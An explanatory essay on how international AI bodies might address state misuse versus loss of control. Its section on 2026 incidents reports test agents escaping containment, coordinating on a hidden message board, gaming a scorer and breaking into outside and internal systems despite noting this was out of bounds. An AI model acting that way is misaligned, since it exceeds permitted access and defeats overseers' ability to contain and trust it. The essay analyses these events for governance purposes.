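# Designing international AI institutions around misuse by states versus loss of control

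## Two kinds of danger and what an international body could do about them

An international AI institution would be a body that states set up by agreement to make rules for the most capable AI systems or to check whether others follow such rules. Some supporters want one because they worry about misuse, which is harm that a person, group or government deliberately causes with an AI system. Others worry about loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. An institution designed to address one of these dangers may be poorly suited to addressing the other.

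In an example of misuse from Wasil's *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024), a government orders an AI system to design a new biological weapon, and the system obeys. In a case of loss of control, a company might give an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) the job of keeping a data centre running. The agent might then work around the engineers' attempts to switch it off, as it would any other outage, even though nobody at the company wanted it to. The usual explanation for such behaviour is misalignment, a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers meant it to have. A misaligned system is not necessarily out of control, since people can often still switch it off.

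Experts who catalogue AI risks tend to put misuse and loss of control in separate categories. An expert report summarised by IISD, a sustainable development think tank, lists crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks under malicious use. It lists possible loss of control under malfunctions, along with unreliability.

Misuse differs from loss of control in that someone intends the harm. The two also differ in what the inspected party knows, which may matter more to an inspector. A government with a secret weapons programme knows what it is hiding, so the inspector has to find out something the government already knows. The developer of a system that is slipping out of control may know no more than the inspector does, so it can answer every question honestly and still be wrong. Real cases are less clear-cut. A company may have no idea that criminals are using its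 model. A developer may have seen warning signs without understanding them, and something like that happened in the summer of 2026.

### The incidents of 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped the environments meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's fullest account is *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

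OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computers. It runs such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, so it had left off many of the safeguards its public models have. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. The agents had no permission to use the internet or talk to one another.

Both restrictions had failed weeks earlier. During training runs in May, agents found that they could use a shared piece of internal software to leave notes for each other and reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this in late May. When heavy agent activity crashed the software in early July, the people leading the response did not know about the message board or its significance. They rebuilt the software, which happened to wipe the board, and the tests resumed.

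By 8 July the agents had a new board. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, investigated what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity was aimed at fooling the automatic scorer. Many agents had impossible tasks, and they broke into Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. They had long since found a way to produce the answers, but they reasoned that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

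*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* sets out Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which begins on 9 July. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. It counted 17,613 actions, the source of the commonly cited figure of about 17,600 actions over five days. Hugging Face later corrected the duration to about four and a half days, about two and a half of them inside its own systems.

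That ended the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents carried on at OpenAI. From 13 to 19 July they worked their way into the company's research computers, and they had administrator access to a research cluster by the time a security alert prompted an investigation on 19 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests, connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in the next day and disclosed its part on 21 July. It then locked away the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) of the model mainly responsible and paused some training. The agents had obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, but they had not copied themselves anywhere. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the weights kept running on OpenAI's computers throughout, so OpenAI could still turn them off.

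OpenAI's own evidence suggests that much of this was ordinary carelessness. For these tests, OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring of the agents' written reasoning, and it estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. With the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in such a test fell by a factor of more than 100. But carelessness does not explain why the agents joined the attack once they could. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds and then joined it anyway. Of 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering pace, over 90% joined quickly and a few refused. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, looked mostly at one week in July, and let OpenAI remove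 non-public information, though they flagged in the text any removal they thought important.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It reported three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and in August it found a fourth, dating from January. In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open, so the model did not have to break out of the test environment.

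One model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Another attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and continued after noting in its reasoning that the company was real. An internal research model broke into an unrelated firm and stopped when it worked out that the target was real. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its first report had not noticed anything.

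On 30 July, Anthropic first judged that the three cases it then knew of were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It withdrew that judgement in its later alignment assessment. After re-running parts of the transcripts and examining the models' internal activity, it concluded that the models had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide anything and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. For someone designing an institution, this change of mind matters more than the damage, which was modest. If an inspector had asked Anthropic in June whether its models had ever attacked an outside company, Anthropic would probably have said no and believed it.

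### What the UN's scientific panel concluded

The UN General Assembly set up a panel of 40 independent experts on AI in August 2025. The panel made the OpenAI case the subject of its first thematic brief, which it released on 21 September 2026. The definition of loss of control used above is the panel's. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI named three conditions that could lead there:

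- a misaligned goal
- the capability to pursue it
- an environment that allows it

Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who co-chairs the panel, said that all three had come together in a real system that summer. The panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It worried more that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. If they can, a safeguard that works today might fail against an agent that can understand and plan around it.

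In its summary of the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel does not predict severe loss of control or estimate how likely it is or when it might come, and it makes no recommendations. It also does not treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable, and it holds that stopping these agents does not guarantee that more capable ones could be stopped. The panel's mandate covers only non-military uses of AI, which leaves out much of what a government bent on misuse would do.

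Whether the July events were a loss of control depends on how the term is defined. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) proposes degrees, from deviation through bounded loss of control to strict loss of control. The OpenAI case presumably belongs towards the mild end, because people stopped the agents once they noticed them. But they were slow to notice, and people do not reliably constrain a system if they can stop it only after they find out about it.

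Some critics reject the whole framing. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because a system given a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and no enforced rules will take harmful shortcuts. In their view, calling the models misaligned shifts the blame from the company to its product, even though liability law already gives grounds to act. They also warn against inferring motives from the text that agents produce. The panel had tried to prevent this by explaining that it used words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour, but Tucker and colleagues found that the brief did not use them consistently in that sense.

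They are right that a company's choices made the incident possible, and the panel agrees with them about the cybersecurity. It is harder to say whether better isolation would be enough, but Anthropic's experiments give some evidence. Its researchers re-ran the model that had published the malicious package, editing the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also believes that none of its incidents would have happened in properly isolated environments. Even then, the model would still have been disposed to keep attacking despite signs of real harm, and an inspector who checked only the isolation would have missed this.

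### What an international body can do

The panel looked beyond national regulators because AI failures can cross borders and no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. In response, states could create an international body with any of several functions, alone or in combination.

- It can set standards, for instance on how developers test a model before release or protect its weights.
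- It can inspect, by sending people or monitoring equipment to check whether a state or company keeps the rules. Some proposals would have it track advanced AI chips much as nuclear inspectors track uranium.
- It can license, so that nobody may train or release a model above a certain level without a permit. Bengio asked for licensing of the most capable AI when he briefed the UN Security Council in September, as Stanciuc reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).
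- It can do research. Ian Hogarth, chair of the UK's AI Safety Institute, proposed a single secure international laboratory for work on superintelligence, with a ban on such work elsewhere. The ban would need inspectors too.
- It can respond to emergencies, by passing on warnings and organising help.
- It can punish, by suspending a member or imposing sanctions, if its members give it that power.

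Some of these tools work better against one danger than the other. Punishment works best on someone who chose to break a rule. Research into controlling AI systems does little to stop a government that fully controls its system and is using it to build weapons. An emergency service is useful against both dangers, whoever is at fault.

The usual model for an international AI body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy, sets safety standards, runs a centre for nuclear emergencies, and inspects states to check that they comply with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Its main appeal as a model is its inspections. Wasil contrasts it with the UN's climate panel and CERN, the European physics laboratory, which mainly serve research and do not verify anyone's compliance. The IAEA also addresses both kinds of danger, since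 its inspections guard against states that intend to build a bomb, while its safety standards and emergency centre deal with accidents that no operator intended. It cannot punish anyone itself. When its inspectors found Iran in violation of the treaty, the agency reported the matter to the UN Security Council. Sanctions followed, and then a negotiated deal, which the United States left in 2018. Wasil adds that the IAEA's founders had seen the atomic bombings of the Second World War, and so agreed about the danger more than governments in 2024 agreed about AI.

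As of December 2026, no international AI agency has powers of inspection. The UN panel writes reports, which will inform a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in May 2027 (Global Issues, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, 2026). In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States did not join them (Hallas, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, 2026). On 24 November the head of the UN was still urging governments to put safeguards in place within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told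 Lenta.ru that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026).

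## The case for an institution built against misuse

Supporters of an institution built against misuse would still want one if every AI system obeyed its instructions perfectly. Perfect obedience would even make one risk worse, since a government or terrorist group that wanted a biological weapon would have more dependable help. Alignment research doesn't address this problem. Somebody has to keep the most dangerous capabilities from people who would use them for harm, and no country can do that alone while chips, software and customers cross borders.

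Governments also have long experience of opponents who act on purpose. Such an opponent usually needs things it can't easily make, and suppliers can refuse to sell them. It has to hide what it is doing, which leaves traces, such as orders that don't match a company's business or chips missing from a data centre. It also weighs risks against benefits, so the prospect of getting caught may deter it. An agency designed on these assumptions would restrict who gets dangerous capabilities, watch those who have them for signs of diversion, and penalise violations. Some people make the much stronger claim that this would be enough protection against AI's dangers in general.

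### Chips, weights, customers and refusals

The best-known plan of this kind is the nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They start from an interest that even rival governments share, which is that none of them wants terrorists to have powerful AI. (To restrain the superpowers themselves, they rely on the threat of sabotage.)

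Hendrycks and his co-authors model their approach on the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, where governments restrict the ingredients as well as the weapons. A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and possible to count. They treat high-end AI chips as the equivalent of fissile material. Governments would monitor shipments, keep inventories, use security features that reveal a chip's location, and stop smuggling. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, lists the approach's other measures as securing model weights and using technical safeguards against misuse.

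Chips get so much attention because the other ingredients of AI are harder to control. CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* argued in 2023 that data and algorithms are practically impossible to control, but that only a handful of companies make the chips for leading models, and Nvidia dominates the top of the market. The United States had already banned exports of the best chips to China in October 2022, and relied on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to support the ban.

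The comparison with fissile material is weaker in two ways. First, Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power, told CyberScoop that better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less computing each year, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't shrink. Second, a chip's location doesn't reveal what it is computing. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so finding it in the wrong place is alarming, but the same AI chips can be used to design a pathogen or process insurance claims.

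Model weights need separate protection because anyone who steals them avoids the expense of training. Training a leading model takes a huge number of chips, but running a copy takes far fewer. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned in 2023 that a single leak would be enough. Developers can limit which employees have access and defend their computers against spies, but these measures may fail. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and one of the works that Hatz reviews concludes that key AI ideas would leak even under security as tight as at Los Alamos. Developers that publish their weights, as China's DeepSeek does, have given up this control altogether.

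A company that keeps its model weights private sells access over the internet, so it can check who its customers are and monitor what they do. Companies that rent out chips can do the same. Scharre proposed licensing the data centres that train advanced models, monitoring who trains there, and rewarding countries that accept these rules with easier access to capable models for peaceful work. IAEA members have a similar bargain, promising not to build a bomb in return for help with nuclear energy and medicine. Carl Robichaud of Longview Philanthropy, which funds work on nuclear risk, said that most states are in the IAEA for these benefits. He doubted that an AI agency would have as much to offer, because the market might spread AI's benefits by itself.

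Finally, developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests. They can also add classifiers, which are programs that screen questions and answers and block the worst. These safeguards work only while the developer controls the model's weights, because anyone else who has the weights can leave out the classifiers and train the refusals away.

### Governments that have acted on the premise

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It cited risks such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit fraud, and it set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the centre to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to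 look for back doors in foreign AI systems. The new names are only weak evidence of what the institutes do, though, because the UK institute kept studying loss of control and launched a £15 million fund for alignment research that July.

President Trump has proposed using AI to catch states that make biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans such weapons but provides no inspectors. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, likens it to a gentleman's agreement. Diplomats negotiated for years over a system to check compliance, until the United States refused to support the result in 2001. Compliance is also technically hard to check, because the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon, and an observer can't immediately tell which it is making. Some experts have concluded that true verification may be impossible.

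On 23 September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the blog The Trench by an observer with 29 years' experience of the treaty's meetings, reports that very little came of it. Trump spent less than two minutes of his 58-minute speech on the subject. The White House published no plan, and the US delegation brought no working paper to the treaty's December meetings. Instead, the delegation held a lunchtime side event on 15 December, where Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary responsible for arms control, described how AI might help states fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph, but did not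 connect it with AI.

By August 2026, the treaty's members were negotiating over what future talks on verification might cover. The daily reports in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) record that the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding". The group works by consensus, and Russia and Iran had objected to parts of its draft in earlier sessions. Its last five days of negotiation start on 7 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports progress on a scientific advisory mechanism but continuing disputes about controls on transfers of materials and technology.

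Concerned about AI-enabled attacks, the administration was meanwhile rebuilding domestic biosecurity work that it had cut (The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*). Sources disagree about whether diplomacy can add much. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published on the day Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September, urged them to start filling a "leadership vacuum" on the subject. The fate of Trump's proposal partly supports Lewis. The speech left open whether the United States would accept binding checks on itself, a question that better software could not have settled.

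The US government has been much more active on the spread of AI to China. On 8 September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory warning about distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

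The agencies allege that the companies evaded customer checks by buying access through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that conceal where requests come from. The companies also allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and switched automatically to another route when one was blocked. If this is right, guarding the weights alone won't prevent copying, because distillation needs only the model's answers. Distillation also weakens chip controls because, according to the agencies, it makes developing a leading model quicker and cheaper. The agencies advised American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share their findings, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the copying less useful.

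China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry said distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power, and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times, 2026).

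The dates in the American account are hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, though they don't explain the discrepancy.

It is also unclear whether distillation counts as misuse. In their summary, NSA, CISA and FBI stress the damage to American technological leadership and do not accuse the six companies of building weapons. A copied model could still help someone build them, especially if the copier leaves out the original's safeguards. But an international agency would have to distinguish the spread of dangerous capabilities from the loss of a commercial lead, and the leading country has a strong incentive to conflate the two.

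The first plan for nuclear control failed because of the same suspicion. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled fissile raw materials and held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. On the same account, the later nonproliferation treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and once both gained from stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons.

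### How much AI helps people who mean harm

The best experiment on biological misuse found that AI helped novices less than many people had feared. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence, though they made only a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 access to the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

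Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps in the procedures. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

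AI may still help despite this result. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models it tested are also well over a year old, and the researchers warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. But the volunteers didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were easier than the real ones, so even a clear success would not have shown that a novice could make a weapon.

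For an institution aimed at states, the most important feature of the trial is that its participants were novices. A government weapons programme employs trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer and know what to ask next. Hong and colleagues suggest that this difference is one reason AI has helped trained researchers in other studies while their own volunteers struggled. The trial is therefore evidence about amateurs, and provides little evidence on whether AI would speed up a state's programme.

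A model can carry out an entire cyberattack because the attack needs no laboratory. OpenAI's agents did so against Hugging Face in July, though nobody had asked them to. They were running without many of the safeguards on OpenAI's public models, so the break-in suggests what a thief would gain by stealing the weights. It doesn't show that criminals can now do this to any company they like, because an ordinary customer would run into refusals and account checks. It also can't settle whether an agency should put misuse or loss of control first, since a model that breaks into a network without orders could also do it on a criminal's orders.

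Neither the trial nor the July break-in involved an attacker who meant harm, so they can't show how much AI already helps malicious attackers. Such an attacker might also bypass the nonproliferation plan by hijacking an AI tool that a company already runs. Tighter control of chips, weights or customers wouldn't prevent this, because the tool would have a legitimate owner. Penalties also have limits. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since 2006 and still has nuclear weapons.

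### When the violator helped to found the agency

A state that misuses AI after helping to set up the agency is a harder problem for this design than an outsider like North Korea. The Biological Weapons Convention named the Soviet Union as one of three governments to keep its official documents. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons anyway, and the treaty's members learned of this from defectors (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

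Supporters of an AI agency could reasonably expect its inspectors to make it more effective than that treaty, which had none, but it would presumably still depend on insiders and exiles. The IAEA had inspectors when Iran began its secret nuclear work, yet it was an Iranian opposition group that publicly exposed the work in 2002, and the inspectors established the violation afterwards. An AI agency would be asking such people to inform on governments far more powerful than Iran's.

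An institution built to stop states from misusing AI would have to report to the governments it polices. The IAEA's board has 35 members, and Wasil and colleagues note that 13 of the seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology. An AI agency built the same way would reserve seats for the states best able to misuse AI, the United States and China, which probably wouldn't join on any other terms. If inspectors caught one of them misusing AI, the board could refer the case to the UN Security Council, where either country could veto any penalty.

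Rivals can instead inspect each other without an agency, as the United States and Russia did under their treaties on long-range nuclear weapons. Such inspections last only while both sides want them. Russia halted on-site inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors in response. Robert Trager, a political scientist, told CyberScoop in 2023 that he knew of no case in which major powers had agreed to limit a technology that they considered very important to their security and for which they had no military substitute.

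A defender can reply that an agency can be worth having even if it doesn't restrain its founders. The nuclear nonproliferation treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons, and there are still only nine nuclear-armed states. Keeping the most capable AI from terrorists and most governments would be an achievement, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set no larger goal for nonproliferation. But the agency would be weakest against the governments with the most capable AI, and other countries would have to trust those governments not to misuse it.

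## The case for an institution built against loss of control

A government that every other country trusted could still build an AI system it couldn't control. Nonproliferation restricts chips and model weights to approved organisations, but one of those organisations could cause an accident. Tighter security around Chernobyl's uranium would not have prevented the 1986 explosion, which happened during a safety test. Supporters of an institution built against loss of control therefore want it to govern how developers train, test and run their systems, as well as who can obtain them.

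*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts its argument from how developers make AI. Engineers run an automated training process that adjusts billions or trillions of weights, rather than writing a model's behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from the weights how the model will act in an unfamiliar situation. Scher and colleagues conclude that a developer can't simply adjust a model to give it the right goals. With most technologies, people learn from failures and fix them, but Scher and colleagues think this wouldn't work with superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because people might not recover from the first serious failure.

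The likelihood of such a failure is still a matter of opinion. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. A poll can't establish the size of the risk, and Scher and colleagues don't fully defend their own, more pessimistic view. But the case for outside control doesn't depend on that view. Governments require strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are far less likely than 10%, even from reactor operators with good intentions.

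Supporters also want the outside check to come early. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, object to auditing a system only after it is built, since it might gain dangerous abilities during training. But supporters disagree about how much development can safely continue before researchers solve alignment.

### Halting development

Scher and colleagues, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose stopping all work on more capable general-purpose AI. They believe that developers are not on track to solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence, and they have drafted a fifteen-article treaty to prevent that outcome. The United States and China would lead it. People could still use existing AI systems, and developers could still build specialised ones for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

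The treaty would limit the computation that goes into training:

- Above 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros), training would be illegal. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10²² operations, a developer would need no permission.
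- Models older than the treaty could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

Members would have 120 days to move their larger chip clusters into declared facilities, which inspectors could visit. The rule would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 such chips would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so a cheat with a few hidden chips could make little progress.

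That holds only while training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a week on those 16 chips would achieve in a little over four years' time what now takes two years. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI and on more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues are reluctant to restrict research but see no other way to keep the limits on computation meaningful.

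A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training runs and decide which research to prohibit. Its director-general could change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days without approval from an Executive Council. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors wouldn't have to determine a developer's intent. This rule is sensible if the danger doesn't depend on intent.

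An inspection of a suspected secret site would need the council's unanimous approval, so either of the two leading powers could veto one on its own soil. To make up for this, each would do its own verification, using its intelligence services and everything the technical body learned.

A violator would normally face diplomacy and sanctions first. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy a data centre by military force, even in a country that had never signed. The council would review the attack only afterwards. Members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate attack, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China keeping that promise after losing a data centre. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first.

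Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development early, partly to keep enforcement tolerable. If governments wait until a dangerous model exists, they will have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. If training methods keep improving, ordinary home computers will eventually be able to train dangerous models, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor those computers.

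Even an early halt would need a lot of policing, though. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, and the technical body could track where they worked. Auditors could work inside former AI companies. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top companies at about 5,000, few enough to track, but they concede that a handful of researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice. Technology could replace some of the inspectors. Keep the Future Human, a related plan for an agency like the IAEA, would require powerful hardware to receive regular authorization from a remote "governor" to keep running. Scher and colleagues expect that developing chips that could resist tampering by a state will take another two to five years.

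The halt may also have come too late to avoid checks on how people use models. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. A halt that began in December 2026 would start with much more capable models, so inspectors would probably have to monitor their use, which is harder than spotting a large training run.

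Such powers could help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept this, but consider the present course more dangerous, because an aligned superintelligence could give between one and ten people unrivalled power. Their expectation that developers will fail at alignment weakens this reply. A better defence is that the treaty would limit who could be watched and why, although the two governments most able to abuse the treaty would also supervise it.

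The halt could last for decades. (Others would settle for a slower pace, such as the AI Futures Project, which wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).) Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for ending it open, but they suggest several:

- alignment researchers have a record of success going back years
- experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence
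- strong controls on misuse and proliferation are in place
- a globally monitored project carries out the development

It is unclear how researchers would build that record. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems, which the treaty would stop anyone from making. The technical body could allow exceptions for safety evaluations, but exceptions large enough to be informative would bring back some of the danger.

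### One joint laboratory

Hausenloy and colleagues would immediately set up a joint project, the Multinational AGI Consortium, with the sole right worldwide to train advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that can do most things people can.) Ian Hogarth described his own version, which he called "the island", in the Financial Times earlier in 2023. Under his plan, companies could sell a system outside the island only once it was provably safe.

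The consortium would start with models about as capable as the best then available, such as GPT-4, and look for equally capable versions that were provably safe. It would slowly move on to more capable models if it succeeded, or stop and wait for a breakthrough if it failed. Its first products would probably be specialised systems for science and medicine, and it would share their results with all members after checking that they were safe. *Taking control* (2023), which restates the plan, lets development proceed once "world leaders and AI experts" have judged it safe and beneficial, so politicians would help make a largely technical decision.

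This plan relies on more optimism about alignment research than a halt does. Hausenloy and colleagues think that researchers could design systems with clear limits if they didn't have to compete with companies building less restricted ones. They admit that they have little experimental evidence for this. In a footnote, they point out that humans are human-level systems and have not wiped out humanity. That shows that general intelligence needn't be fatal, but it doesn't explain how to build it safely.

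The laboratory might also lose control of its own systems. Hausenloy and colleagues would cut it off from the internet, divide its scientists into separate groups and put it in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore. But isolation can fail, as it did at OpenAI in 2026, and this laboratory would be working on the most capable systems in the world. Unlike a company, it could stop without losing to a competitor, but its members might press it to continue because they would have joined partly for the medical and economic benefits.

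A single laboratory would also make mistakes that no rival could catch. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that varied research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and they would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories. But each additional site would need guarding, and the groups would need enough independence to disagree.

If the laboratory succeeded, it would also concentrate power. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), Bengio treats the concentration of power among strong actors as a catastrophic risk alongside loss of control. Hausenloy and colleagues would share the benefits among all members, but this wouldn't settle who could give the laboratory's systems orders. For security, they might let only some members take part in the most advanced research. The other members would have given up the right to build such systems themselves,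 and would have to trust the participating members not to use the laboratory's work against them.

In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed banning everyone else from training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the same limit that Scher and colleagues chose two years later. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a run of that size could achieve about nine times as much in 2025 as in 2023. Hausenloy and colleagues recognised that the limit would have to come down.

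They also thought that enforcement within each country would need no new monitoring, because cloud companies already record the size of their customers' training runs. But Google is both a cloud company and a leading developer, so it would be reporting on itself. Their paper leaves open whether governments would agree to such a ban. Miotti, a co-author, has since put the emphasis on the ban. In September 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot".

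### Licences that depend on proof of safety

Licensing would leave development with companies but put the burden of proof on them. Bengio's model is the licensing of nuclear power, as Stanciuc reported in *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (2026). In a statement to US senators, Bengio recommended that anyone planning an AI system that could be catastrophically dangerous, "in the wrong hands or through loss of control", should have to demonstrate that it would be safe, both before full training and before release. He also wanted an off-switch that the regulator could trigger.

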